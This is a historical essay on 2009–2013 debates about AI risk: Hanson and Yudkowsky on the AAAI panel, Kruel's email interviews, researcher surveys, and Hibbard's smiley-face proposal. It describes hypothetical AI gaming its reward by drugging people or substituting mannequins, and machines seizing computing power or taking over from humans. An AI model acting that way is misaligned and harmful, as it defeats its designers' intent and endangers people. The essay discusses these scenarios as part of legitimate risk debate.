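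### The argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky were both guessing at what experts thought. Yudkowsky replied by asking who besides Hanson had considered his arguments. Hanson said he meant people in AI and in the study of long-term economic growth, but he was going by informal conversations and did not want to name anyone. Yudkowsky knew of no other academic who had even tried, apart from Bostrom and his colleagues, and as far as he knew, Bostrom did not particularly disagree with him. Later in the thread he remembered two more, Omohundro and the AI researcher Peter Cheeseman.

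Hanson then pointed to the AAAI panel, whose members were publicly known. He wrote that some of them had surely considered the arguments at least somewhat, so Yudkowsky could discuss why they disagreed with him.

Yudkowsky had not particularly looked at the report. He thought others at the Singularity Institute had, and he expected they would have told him about any analysis that was serious or new by their standards. He also felt very little need to explain why people who had not read his arguments disagreed.

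The next question, probably also Hanson's, was how many of Yudkowsky's words a world-class AI expert would have to read before the expert's disagreement needed explaining. Yudkowsky gave no number. He said he would take notice if someone, whether or not they had read him, took his account of how an intelligence explosion feeds on itself, drew a different feedback cycle, and explained why it fitted the historical evidence equally well. He called this "modular analysis", which means breaking the question into parts and judging each one separately. His example was David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind who had spoken at the Singularity Institute's conference, the Singularity Summit. If Chalmers had reached different conclusions about how fast intelligence would rise, Yudkowsky would have owed him a serious reply, but only on the parts that Chalmers had analysed. He expected most experts to make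 a snap judgement instead.

Hanson quoted the chairs' report to Yudkowsky. The panelists had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, so Hanson found it hard to believe that they had never imagined growth in intelligence that depends on the level already reached. Yudkowsky answered that the report listed no arguments. He acknowledged that there were smart people on the panel, naming Horvitz, but said experience had taught him to be pessimistic. He also asked why Hanson was so optimistic this time, when he was usually cynical about academics who gain no status by getting a question right and lose some by taking a silly-sounding idea seriously.

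Hanson did not really answer that. He asked whether it was always pointless to listen to distinguished academics who had not shown how they broke a problem into parts. Yudkowsky replied that worrying about hidden analyses felt more like worrying about his own status than like working. He said he could not see why anyone on the panel who had a deep analysis would not simply present it.

The next comment was the sharpest, and it is very probably Hanson's, since he repeated its complaints on his own blog soon afterwards. The commenter told Yudkowsky that he had not written up his key arguments in a compact form and a standard style, submitted them to standard journals, or asked any of the panelists for their reasons, yet expected Horvitz to "show up" before he would listen. The commenter called this a status contest. Yudkowsky would not go to the panelists because that would admit that they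 ranked higher, and they would not come to him because they ranked higher by ordinary standards. They would therefore not talk, and Yudkowsky could say that he had heard no reasons worth considering.

Yudkowsky called this "slightly silly". He said he did not expect senior researchers to pay attention to him unless he made a huge effort, and probably not even then, so he had not made one. If Horvitz asked, Yudkowsky would send him the 2008 chapter on AI and global risk and take whatever time he needed to organise his own blog posts into a sequence with summaries. He added that he had talked with Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, and would not have brushed him off.

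Another commenter, mormon2, told Yudkowsky that no academic would read through all the blog material when a concise paper would do. The commenter thought the Singularity Institute lacked the people and money to build a Friendly AI outside the academic or professional world, and so had to win that world over. Yudkowsky replied only that this revealed "the utter difference of working assumptions". He apparently expected a small group to solve the problem without the field's help, so failing to convince AAAI would have mattered little to him. That may explain his lack of effort better than either status or pessimism does.

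His pessimism about a hearing was plausible, but he had a chapter ready to send, and an email to Horvitz would have taken him a few minutes. The huge effort he described was for persuading the panelists, and asking them for their reasons would have taken much less.

### What ideal reasoners would do

The quarrel drew on a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, who proved in 1976 that two ideal reasoners who start from the same probabilities cannot knowingly disagree. "Ideal" means that they revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for taking account of evidence. "Knowingly" means that each knows the other's current probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Their probabilities must then be equal, even if they have seen different evidence and never describe it to each other.

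A small case shows why. Anna and Ben both start at 50% that a sealed machine works. Anna runs a test that working machines pass four times as often as broken ones. The machine passes, and she moves to 80%. Ben runs an unrelated test and gets a result that is nine times as likely from a broken machine, so he moves to 10%. They now tell each other only their percentages. Each knows where the other started and can work out how strong the other's evidence must be:

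odds that the machine works = 1 × 4 × 1/9 = 4/9, a probability of about 31%

Both end at 31%. Anna has moved a long way towards Ben without learning anything about his test, because his number was itself evidence.

Hanson and the economist Tyler Cowen had extended Aumann's result, showing that even under several weaker assumptions, something must have gone wrong when two such people keep disagreeing. Hanson therefore saw the panel's scepticism the way Anna should see Ben's 10%. He asked why Yudkowsky, who had found this research interesting in the abstract, gave it so little weight in his own case.

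Yudkowsky thought that Aumann's agreement theorem did not apply to his disagreement with the panel. He wrote that two ideal reasoners would converge, but that a person does not become more like them by imitating their agreement. He would worry about the theorem if the other party knew his arguments, took them very seriously, took the problem of disagreeing with him in particular seriously, and felt the gravity of making him change his mind. He thought that nothing remotely like these conditions held with the panel. He had practised this kind of agreement a little with Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, and had tried it at a LessWrong meetup.

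Yudkowsky dismissed the research because he doubted that the panelists were rational. Hanson answered that they probably doubted Yudkowsky's rationality too, and wrote, "you are probably both right". He thought the same logic still applied to irrational people, who should therefore take each other's disagreement seriously.

Hanson is right that the exact theorem is not needed here, because an opinion can be evidence even if its holder is far from ideal. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely experts are to be sceptical if an intelligence explosion is unlikely than if it is a serious possibility. Suppose the panel had a 90% chance of being sceptical in the first case and a 30% chance in the second. A reader who starts at 50% that the possibility is serious should then drop to 25%. If the panelists would dismiss almost anything that sounds like science fiction, so that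 the figures are 95% and 90%, the same reader should drop only to about 49%.

Yudkowsky's claim about snap judgements in effect placed the panel in the second case. He illustrated it with Lord Kelvin, the physicist who rejected flying machines. Yudkowsky wrote that Kelvin's mistake was to rely on a bare intuition of absurdity while the Wright brothers were using actual mathematics, and that his authority was no problem in itself. Yudkowsky admitted that the contrast between the panel and himself was less pronounced. He also had a low opinion of enthusiasts who were sure that AI would come soon and do no wrong, and of his own early years in the subject, when he had talked "complete nonsense". He thought that everyone in such a field has to show their work.

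They also disagreed about who the experts were. Yudkowsky described the panelists as eminent scientists from outside his field. Hanson called it "hubris of the first order" to claim the future of AI as one's own field and place leading AI researchers outside it. Yudkowsky replied that Daphne Koller, a leading researcher on reasoning under uncertainty, almost certainly knew more than he did about the future of the techniques she worked on, but he did not see what followed from that. Knowledge of current methods helps a person judge how far those methods are from human ability, but it helps much less in predicting what a machine would do once it could redesign itself. The experts' advantage turned out to be modest even on timing, as their surprise at deep learning showed.

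### The report as evidence

The chairs' report contains evidence both for and against the view that the panel made a snap judgement. Horvitz and Selman wrote that, besides the writing Hanson mentioned, the panelists had reviewed efforts to develop principles for guiding the behaviour of autonomous systems, some of them close in spirit to Asimov's laws, so they gave the subject more than a glance. The call for a better definition of "intelligence explosion" also suggests some thought, because people who had given the idea none would be unlikely to notice that it needed one. Hanson's guess that the panel had considered the basic idea is therefore reasonable.

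His further claim, that the panelists had weighed Yudkowsky's arguments and found them unconvincing, has much less support. Horvitz and Selman described the panel as sceptical of the radical views of "futurists and science-fiction authors" and cited no essay by an AI risk thinker. When Hanson wrote that the panelists had judged how much attention Yudkowsky's arguments deserved, Yudkowsky replied, "They have no idea I exist." He could not know that about all 25 of them, and a commenter, Tim Tyler, suggested that he was underestimating his own fame. Even if Tyler was right, the panel's rejection of futurists' predictions was not a rejection of Yudkowsky's argument about mistaken goals.

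Yudkowsky's best evidence was that the panel had given no reasons. He asked why people with a deep analysis would not present it. This evidence was weaker in November 2009, when the panel could still have been writing its final report. The report never appeared, and Selman later described the panel's scepticism, so Yudkowsky's guess looks better in hindsight.

Another commenter listed dozens of questions about how such a panel might reach its view. One was whether AI researchers had learned to avoid any claim that resembled the field's old false promises, whatever its merits. Another was whether the report would mention panelists who found the intelligence explosion plausible if they were in the minority. In the end, the report left out McAllester's dissent.

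McAllester's dissent weakens both positions. Hanson had treated the panel as experts who disagreed with Yudkowsky, but McAllester, one of the members closest to the question, partly agreed with him. Yudkowsky had assumed that nobody on the panel had done more than react. Joshua Fox, another commenter in 2009, had said that it must be possible to talk with some of these people, in public or in private. An email later drew out McAllester's dissent, which proved Fox right.

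### When should a contrarian be believed?

Hanson soon set out his view in a separate post, *Contrarian Excuses* (Hanson, 2009), which he said was inspired by his argument with Yudkowsky in the thread. He claimed that contrarian views, those that most experts reject, are on average less accurate than standard ones. An honest contrarian, he argued, should admit that a neutral outsider will think the view less likely, though perhaps likely enough to deserve investigation. In his view, a contrarian who wants more credence than that should point to some outside indicator, a visible sign that correlates with contrarians being right.

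Hanson listed the excuses that contrarians offer instead. One is that people laughed at Galileo too. Another is that the experts are biased, but Hanson answered that contrarians have at least as many biases. The other two are close to what Yudkowsky had said. Some contrarians count only detailed, explicit arguments, and they win because advocates always write more than critics do. Others count only critics who have studied most of the material. If critics do study it, the advocates can write more and complain that nobody has read the new part, or say that the critics know too little mathematics. The question about how many words an expert must read was aimed at this last excuse.

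The objection is strong when only the advocate can apply the standard. That was only partly true of Yudkowsky's standard. He offered to take seriously an expert who had never read his work, provided the expert had analysed the problem in parts, but he still decided what counted as analysis.

Hanson supported his claim about averages in *Best Case Contrarians*. He argued that, across many topics, the middle estimate of a quantity such as the chance of rain tomorrow is the most accurate on average, and accuracy falls towards the ends. People with estimates near either end need some unusual feature that suggests they know more than the others. This argument is hard to apply to the AAAI panel because the chairs published no estimates. "Overall skepticism" could mean that the middle panelist gave an intelligence explosion one chance in ten or one in a million, and how much preparation makes sense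 for a catastrophe depends on that difference.

Hanson also allowed that a contrarian view may be likely enough to warrant investigation, and AAAI had set up its panel to investigate. If the panel's members rejected the warnings because of who gave them, they had not done that investigation, so under Hanson's rule a neutral outsider should give their verdict less weight.

One commenter applied the rule to Hanson, who believed in cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Most biologists reject it, and the commenter thought few of them had ever looked into it. Hanson agreed that cryonics was a good test case and still asked how an outsider, or an insider with doubts, can tell when contrarians are right. The commenter komponisto proposed looking at the contrarians' associates. Komponisto argued that academics had reason to read Yudkowsky because he had written on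 the same blog as Hanson and Bostrom, so their silence meant they either agreed with him or had not heard of him. Hanson thought that writing on a blog affiliated with Oxford was not nearly enough to make academics write detailed rebuttals.

In December 2009 Yudkowsky sketched a different indicator. He picked questions that many people got wrong but whose right answers he thought were certain, such as whether God exists and whether the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true. A poll could then show what else the people who answered correctly tended to believe. If they were much more likely than other contrarians to believe in cold fusion, he would consider looking into it. But because Yudkowsky chose the answers, an AI researcher who rejects many-worlds has no reason to accept the test. Hanson had already written that contrarians do not get to choose the standard by which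 outsiders judge them. Hanson's test stayed in use on LessWrong, where a later post, *Is my view contrarian?*, quoted it at the start.

### Other responses

Some people in the 2009 thread explained the disagreement by motive. Vassar denied that most experts disagreed once they had a precise statement of the claims. He thought people who roughly shared Hanson's position disagreed mainly because they were attracted to libertarianism, which made a single controlling system sound too evil to accept. Tyler suspected the Singularity Institute of spreading fear to raise money, and the academics of writing reassuring papers to protect their funding. Vassar asked Tyler how many people he imagined were getting rich from worry about AI. None of them had evidence about any particular panelist's motives. Every side can offer explanations like these, which is why Hanson had put the experts' bias on his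 list of excuses.

The argument was not well remembered even on LessWrong. In May 2010 a member found the panel's conclusions on the technology forum Hacker News and posted them in LessWrong's monthly open thread. The member wondered how "we" had missed the report, but Yudkowsky and Hanson had quoted and disputed it on the same site six months earlier. The member had found nothing from the panel that justified its position.

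Hanson kept using the report. In June 2011 he and Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion in person at the trading firm Jane Street. A commenter on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* wrote that Hanson cited the AAAI paper, which the commenter described as railing against alarmism. Another remark there attributed the panel's position to a tussle over funding, as Tyler had done in 2009.

In 2012 the chairs' report appeared in an academic collection on the singularity, with commentaries by Itamar Arel, an engineer who worked on artificial general intelligence, and by Vinge. This was still the interim report, so Arel and Vinge had no more of the panel's published reasoning to comment on than Yudkowsky had in 2009.

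## What did AI researchers answer when they were asked directly?

When Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the AAAI panel, neither had asked its members for their reasons. From 2011, Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, emailed researchers a list of questions and published their answers. AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about the future of AI, counts 37 respondents in its summary, *Kruel AI Interviews*. In 2012–2013 the philosopher Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a more formal survey, which included the most-cited researchers in the field.

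### Kruel's emails

Kruel told the people he wrote to that he was not a journalist, had no formal academic affiliation, and was interviewing them for a community blog. He wrote in his email that he wanted to estimate how academics saw the risks from AI, and he said on LessWrong that he also wanted to raise their awareness. Trying to do both can distort the estimate, because a questionnaire meant to worry people is a poor measure of how worried they are. The Singularity Institute did not run the series, but Kruel said that it knew what his emails looked like and that he asked it for help when he had to answer an expert.

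He had no fixed rule for choosing people. He wrote to highly cited researchers, people with Wikipedia entries, authors he found by searching for terms such as "reinforcement learning", and anyone LessWrong readers suggested. He also published answers from people who volunteered them. He wrote first to Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, who never replied. Most of the others had not replied by June 2011 either. AI Impacts does not report how many emails he sent to get the 37 answers, so the response rate is unknown.

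The 37 were a mixed group. The list of interviews on LessWrong has 36 names, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the statistician Larry Wasserman and the historian Richard Carrier. AI Impacts sorted the 27 people whose forecasts were detailed enough to use and found 10 AGI researchers, 13 other AI researchers, one futurist and three others. More than a third of these 27 came from the small AGI community.

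In his early questions, Kruel asked when "roughly human-level machine intelligence" would arrive and how probable human extinction was "as a result of badly done AI". He defined badly done AI as an AGI that could modify itself and was "not provably non-dangerous". Kevin Korb, an AI researcher at Monash University, pointed out that little is provable outside mathematics. Practically any self-modifying AGI would therefore count as badly done under Kruel's definition, however carefully its makers had worked.

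Pat Hayes, a veteran researcher on how machines can represent knowledge, also rejected the term "human-level". He thought machines were already superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others, so intelligence could not be measured on a single scale like sea level. Kruel twice asked readers for better wording and, by his own account on LessWrong, changed the questions both times. The later version asked about an AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, or unevenly better. He also limited the extinction question to 100 years after Korb observed that humanity is certain to die out eventually. The published results therefore combine answers to different questions.

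### Timing

Among the twenty people who gave dates for all three probabilities, the median answers were 2025 for a 10% chance of human-level AI, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. Individual answers varied widely around these medians.

| Respondent | 10% / 50% / 90% chance of human-level AI | Human extinction from badly done AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 2018 / 2028 / 2050 | 5% to 50% soon after human-level AI |
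| Nils Nilsson | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.01% this century |
| Brandon Rohrer | 2032 / 2052 / 2072 | below 1% |
| Tim Finin | in 20 / 100 / 200 years | 0.001 |
| Kevin Korb | 2050 / 2200 / 2500 | no figure |
| Donald Loveland | 50% in over 100 years, 90% in 200 | 95% "ultimately" |
| Pat Hayes | rejected the question | zero |

Much of the spread is between AGI researchers and everyone else. Legg, Laurent Orseau, Eray Ozkural, Richard Loosemore and Monica Anderson all worked on general AI and put the 50% date between 2020 and 2032. Nilsson, Rohrer, Finin, Korb and Loveland, who had more conventional careers, put it at 2050 or later. The median of 2035 lies between the two groups and would have shifted by decades if Kruel had reached a different mix of people.

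The median also leaves out those who would not give dates, several of whom were sceptics. John Tromp, who worked on the mathematics of the board game Go, did not expect such a machine in his lifetime and refused to look further ahead. The computer scientist Peter Gacs said only that jokes about the stupidity of machines would not go out of date for at least 80 more years. Hector Levesque, a Canadian researcher on machine reasoning, had "no idea". The median would probably have been later if all of them had named a year.

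Nilsson, an emeritus professor at Stanford and one of the founders of AI research, replaced the vague term "human-level" with a test he had proposed some years before. He asked when machines would do around 80% of human jobs as well as people or better. An observer could in principle check whether this had happened, although the test leaves open how to count jobs.

### Speed

Researchers disagreed widely about how fast an AI could improve itself. Kruel asked how likely a human-level AI was to improve itself to vastly superhuman ability within hours, days or five years. Nilsson said 5%, 50% and 90%. Finin, a professor at the University of Maryland, said 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.01. Hayes said zero, because nobody had demonstrated useful self-modification. He argued that learning makes people better informed but not more intelligent, and that the same is true of machines.

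Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led a research group at the Swiss institute where Legg had taken his doctorate, gave the boldest answer. In XiXiDu (2011), *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he called the chance of such a rise within hours or days "high for the next few decades", mostly because some of his own work seemed "almost there". He meant the Gödel machine, a program design he had published in 2003. The program can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for improvements, once it has proved that the rewrite will serve its goal.

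The design is optimal in theory because the theory ignores a fixed overhead, which can be enormous in practice. One reader noted that a brute-force search through all programs of up to a megabyte involves numbers around two to the power of a million. Schmidhuber conceded that the overhead mattered for many real problems, which he called "small and simple". Another reader joked that Schmidhuber would be taken more seriously if he made fewer claims like this.

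An expert who replied on condition of anonymity made the best argument against a fast rise. He wrote that many human beings with human-level intelligence had worked on AI for a long time without producing a machine equal to one of them, and asked why a human-level AI would have more luck at improving itself. The comparison is a fair warning that the first step is difficult. It is less convincing about later steps, because whoever has built one such machine knows how to build it and can run many copies, which nobody can do with a good researcher.

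Legg instead expected that the people who understood the first human-level AI would scale it up to well above human ability, and that the machine would then improve itself. He could not tell how fast this self-improvement would go. It could be very fast, or it could be impossible, because even the best algorithms might gain less and less intelligence from each addition of computing power.

### Goals

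Hayes's answer on extinction was "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." His reason was that a manufactured system has no emotional attitude to people and no lust for power unless somebody builds them in. He imagined a superintelligent machine as an "unworldly boffin" who answers questions and otherwise wants to be left alone.

A LessWrong reader replied that a machine with no feelings about people was exactly what they meant by an unfriendly one, and that, given a hard question, it would turn whatever it could reach into more computing power. Hayes and the reader were imagining different machines. A program that computes an answer and stops does not score plans, as Omohundro's chess robot does, so it has no reason to seize anything, and Hayes would be right about it. Orseau also thought a question-answering system was the safest kind of AI, but he added that one barred from taking any action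 could not learn on its own and might never become as intelligent as its makers wanted. Such a system may therefore be safe only as long as it is not very capable.

Nilsson's answers are harder to reconcile. He gave a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2100 and a 90% chance that it would become superhuman within five years. Together these imply about an 80% chance of superhuman machines this century or soon after. Yet he put the chance of human extinction from AI in the same period at one in ten thousand. LessWrong readers noticed the gap and suggested that a machine could be superhuman by Nilsson's test, which was doing people's jobs better than they do, without being able or inclined to take over. He may also have expected safety work to succeed, since he wanted more of it. He accepted most of what the Singularity Institute said about how fast AI would advance, but very little of what it said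 about the outcome.

Michael Dyer, a professor who had spent his career on getting computers to understand language, thought Ray Kurzweil's date for the singularity, around the middle of the century, was at least 50 years too early. But he called the loss of human dominance "a foregone conclusion" and put its probability at 100%. He thought people would escape extinction only if their "robot masters" decided to keep some of them, and that Asimov's built-in laws would not help because robots would remove them when they designed their successors. That is close to the Singularity Institute's worry, although Omohundro had argued that a machine would normally protect its goals when it rewrote itself.

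Loveland, a retired specialist in automated theorem proving, gave the highest figure, 95%, but was not alarmed. He thought humans were safe from an AI takeover this century. He saw artificial minds replacing people as the next stage of evolution, and hoped humanity would last long enough for that to happen. His attitude was nearer to Moravec's than to Yudkowsky's, though his number alone would suggest otherwise.

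AI Impacts concluded that most respondents found extinction through AI implausible. The answers it reproduces support this, although it chose them arbitrarily. Several were dismissive. Peter Bentley of University College London wrote, "It's more likely that your pot plant will take over the world." Others gave low estimates without being dismissive. Gacs said about 1%, a risk that most people would not accept from a power station.

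### Usefulness

Some researchers who thought the danger small or distant still saw value in working on it. Korb gave the latest dates in the table but called research on the risks "the key issue in the ethics of AI". He thought that AI research might have to stop if nobody could make a good case for its safety, though he saw no project close to success. Nilsson wanted slightly more money for safety work immediately and vastly more as AGI came nearer. David Plaisted, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, was surprised that more people were not concerned, but he wasn't worried himself because the problems of AI seemed to him so difficult. Finin saw no need for more work, and neither did Rohrer, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories.

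Legg's reply agreed with the Singularity Institute about the stakes. AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered germ close behind. He wanted much more spending on the problem and thought awareness of it was too low. But he saw a "chicken and egg" issue in trying to make a human-level AI safe when researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how such an AI would work. He thought useful work could be done on some theoretical questions, but that abstract analysis without a concrete understanding of AGI would be "very shaky". A reader objected that people can understand a range of designs, and check that it is safe, before they build anything within it. That works only if they can guess which range the eventual machine will belong to, which is difficult when they don't know how it will work.

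He also worried that raising awareness could lead to an arms race. By the time mainstream researchers started to care, he wrote, companies or governments might be secretly panicking.

Schmidhuber wrote that all attempts to ensure that only provably friendly AIs exist "seem doomed", because once somebody publishes a working recipe, many users will give their machines many different goals. Competition would then decide which goals survive. A reader concluded that nobody should publish the recipe, and was shocked that Schmidhuber had not concluded the same. Friendly AI as Yudkowsky described it would have to come first and stay ahead, so Schmidhuber's objection depends on whether one machine can advance fast enough that later users' goals do not matter.

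### How LessWrong readers received the answers

Unlike the AAAI panel, the interviews gave AI risk thinkers reasons attributed to named researchers. Readers studied these reasons closely, but often treated them as mistakes to correct. One reader called Hayes the most clueless of the first group. Others noted that nobody in the second group except Nilsson, who had recommended an article by Omohundro, seemed to know Omohundro's argument. This supports Yudkowsky's guess that experts were reacting to something other than his case, but only weakly, because Kruel's email did not contain the case and only offered further reading to those who wanted it.

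The researchers also read the comments, and Kruel passed on a few of their remarks. One had enjoyed the discussion, another joked about no longer wanting to post anything, and one wrote, "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot." A reader then asked Kruel to discourage negative comments that merely repeated LessWrong's standard arguments.

Readers also criticised the questions. One warned that they seemed loaded and would make Kruel look uninformed, which might make researchers less receptive to serious discussion of AI risk. This reader thought the worst was the question about a rise within hours or days, which came with a note about the speed of the machine's internet connection. Gacs, one of the recipients, thought Kurzweil's books, which he had not read, had influenced the questions and the website. Bentley called the question about speed "rather silly", and Loosemore rejected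 the premises of the question about extinction.

At a reader's suggestion, Kruel also asked whether the experts knew formal ideas of optimal AI design such as AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that no real computer can run. The reader hoped the question would make researchers think beyond the programs they worked on. Another reader thought it would show them that Kruel belonged. A third disagreed, saying that even open-minded machine learning researchers found AIXI silly, so the question would mark him as an outsider.

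Carl Shulman, who wrote often on AI risk, objected to the method. In a comment on the Schmidhuber interview, he warned that a short, unsolicited email, followed by "unpleasant criticism from laymen", could sour researchers on the subject. He wrote that Bostrom's academic book, due the following year, could make the case in full. It came out in 2014. His advice was sensible about first impressions, but if everyone had followed it, most of these people would not have given direct answers.

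Not everyone liked Kruel's interviews, even as a record. One version of LessWrong's wiki page *Interview series on risks from AI*, preserved in its edit history, called the series "poorly thought-out". *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) collects the posts and their scores. The interview with Legg, who shared the readers' concern, has 88 points, while the four group interviews, which included most of the sceptics, have between 19 and 45. This pattern is consistent with readers preferring interviewees who agreed with them, though fame and quality also affect votes.

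Outside LessWrong, some people used the answers to alarm readers and others used them to reassure. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* presented Legg's replies as a prophecy of doom. *Experts' Answers to Kruel's Questions on the Risks of AI*, a post by the Icelandic research institute IIIM, said that the replies of Kristinn Thórisson and John Laird had helped to dispel misconceptions. Legg kept to his date of 2028, and told TIME in 2023 that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had once thought it "pretty crazy" but no longer did.

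### The Müller and Bostrom survey

Unlike Kruel, Müller and Bostrom knew how many people they had asked, which was an important improvement. They collected their answers in 2012 and 2013 and published them in 2016 in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Their questionnaire went to four groups and asked when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

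| Group | Replies | Median year for 10% / 50% / 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 / 2048 / 2080 |
| Participants in two AGI conferences in 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 / 2040 / 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 / 2050 / 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 / 2050 / 2070 |
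| All four groups | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 / 2040 / 2075 |

The combined date of 2040 is a poor guide to mainstream opinion, since 42% of the replies came from the AGI conferences. The relevant row is the one for the 100 most-cited authors. Its median for an even chance is 2050, ten years later than the AGI group's and the same year Nilsson had given Kruel.

The most-cited authors' median estimates were a 5% chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within two years of reaching high-level machine intelligence, and a 50% chance within thirty years. Most of them therefore thought a hard takeoff was unlikely, but they did not dismiss superintelligence. Asked to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, they gave an average of 60% to good or extremely good results and 8% to an extremely bad one, meaning an existential catastrophe. The AGI group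 gave 24% to an extremely bad result.

An average of 8% is far above Hayes's zero, but it doesn't show how much the 29 respondents agreed. The average would be about the same if they all put the chance at 8%, or if three put it at 80% and the other 26 at zero.

Self-selection is the greater problem. Of the 100 most-cited authors, 71 did not answer, and people who find a question silly are less likely to spend time on it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. If two thirds of those 71 would have named a date after 2050, the median for all 100 would also be after 2050. The survey does show that some leading researchers considered human-level AI likely within decades and a catastrophe possible, at a time when the AAAI panel's report was still the closest thing the field had to an official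 view. It can't be used to estimate what proportion of the field agreed with them.

Kruel's interviews have a worse sample but include the researchers' reasons. Korb and Finin both put human-level AI about a century away or more, but only Korb thought the risks were urgent as a matter of principle. A survey that covered only dates would have shown them in agreement.

Scott Alexander's list of concerned researchers doesn't show what proportion of researchers were concerned either, because he included only the most prestigious names, as Krakovna (2015) noted in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*.

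### Later surveys

Starting in 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at the main machine learning conferences, so AGI enthusiasts were no longer heavily represented. In the first survey, 352 researchers replied, about 21% of those contacted. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years. In the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047.

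That is close to the 2050 given by the most-cited authors, but the later question described a more capable machine. Müller and Bostrom had asked about a machine equal to a typical person in most professions, while Grace and colleagues asked about one better than people at everything. Opinion had therefore moved further than the dates suggest. Wording still made a large difference. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, respondents gave 2116 as the date for an even chance.

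The median respondent in 2023 put the chance of human extinction at about 5%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Only about 15% of those contacted took part, so self-selection may have skewed the results. But the sample was nearly a hundred times the size of the 2013 sample of 29 most-cited authors, and its members worked in the mainstream of the field.

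## What did AGI researchers dispute with the Singularity Institute?

The Singularity Institute had its longest technical disputes with people at the edge of AI research. Bill Hibbard, the target of Yudkowsky's smiley-face example, was a visualisation specialist who had written a book about superintelligent machines. Ben Goertzel, Pei Wang and Richard Loosemore were AGI researchers, and Loosemore had also answered Kruel's emails. All four expected people to build machines with general intelligence, which gave them a reason to read the institute's essays that most AAAI members lacked. Their replies can't be treated as representative of mainstream researchers' views. But they had engaged with the argument in detail, which Yudkowsky doubted more than a few academics had done, and they still rejected parts of it.

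### Hibbard and the smiling faces

Hibbard first published his proposal in a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected built-in laws like Asimov's because laws are always ambiguous, and imagined "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted machines whose basic motive was love for all humans. Builders would first train simple machines to recognise happy faces and voices, then wire the result permanently into a more intelligent machine as its reward. Hibbard himself noticed that a machine that simply maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people.

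Hibbard's dispute with Yudkowsky started with politics. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) objected that the institute ignored the need for government regulation. It also left words such as "good" and "mistaken" undefined, so a corporation or an army could interpret them to suit itself. Yudkowsky (2003) replied by email that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the problem was people doing it by accident. He listed six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making, including that there would be no hard takeoff, that anyone could give an AI any morality they liked, and that government workers could tell from a design whether it was safe.

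Hibbard denied holding several of the positions attributed to him. He said he had never claimed that building safe AI was easy, and he pointed out that governments already regulated nuclear power plants. Goertzel joined the discussion, and Hibbard quoted him in a message as saying that the main division was between people who considered a hard takeoff reasonably likely and people who expected a soft one.

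At the end of May 2003, Yudkowsky raised an objection that later became famous. He argued that a machine rewarded for happy faces and voices could earn its reward with a euphoric drug, or by making "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins", and that it would seem to work well until it was strong enough to replace people. Hibbard answered that a system chasing immediate rewards was not intelligent. An intelligent one, he argued, would build a model of the world and learn that human happiness goes with family, food, freedom and friends. He wrote that a baby's love for its mother starts with warmth and milk and grows into something much richer. He added that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice was one of his own simple values, but it had never led him to consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

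Hibbard's example is appealing, but it assumes the point in dispute. He cares about his wife and can tell how she is from the sound of her voice, whereas Yudkowsky worried that a machine might care about the sound itself.

### Telling things apart and sorting them

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft of his chapter on AI and global risk, in which he replaced the mannequins with tiny pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) protested in an email to several mailing lists that Yudkowsky had confused his idea with primitive neural networks, assumed a poor implementation of it, and ignored a newer version from 2004.

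Yudkowsky explained the next day why he had singled out Hibbard. The book's editors wanted him to quote specific people, but he had mostly met such ideas in conversation or on email lists, whereas Hibbard had published his in what Yudkowsky called "a peer-reviewed AI journal". It was actually a column in a graphics magazine. The chapter was Yudkowsky's main attempt to reach an academic audience, but the person it named for this mistake was someone few AI researchers would have recognised as a spokesman.

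Hibbard mainly argued that the scenario of a machine filling the galaxy with smiley faces contradicted itself. Such a machine would have to be extremely intelligent, yet it supposedly couldn't tell a smiley face from a person, a distinction even simple neural networks can learn. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of preferring "drama over reason".

In his best reply, on 12 June, Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell the two apart, but said the question was whether it would put them in different classes. A machine can distinguish two pictures that differ in a single dot, but nothing in a picture shows whether it is an example of what the programmer wanted. That information has to come from the training examples and the way the machine generalises from them.

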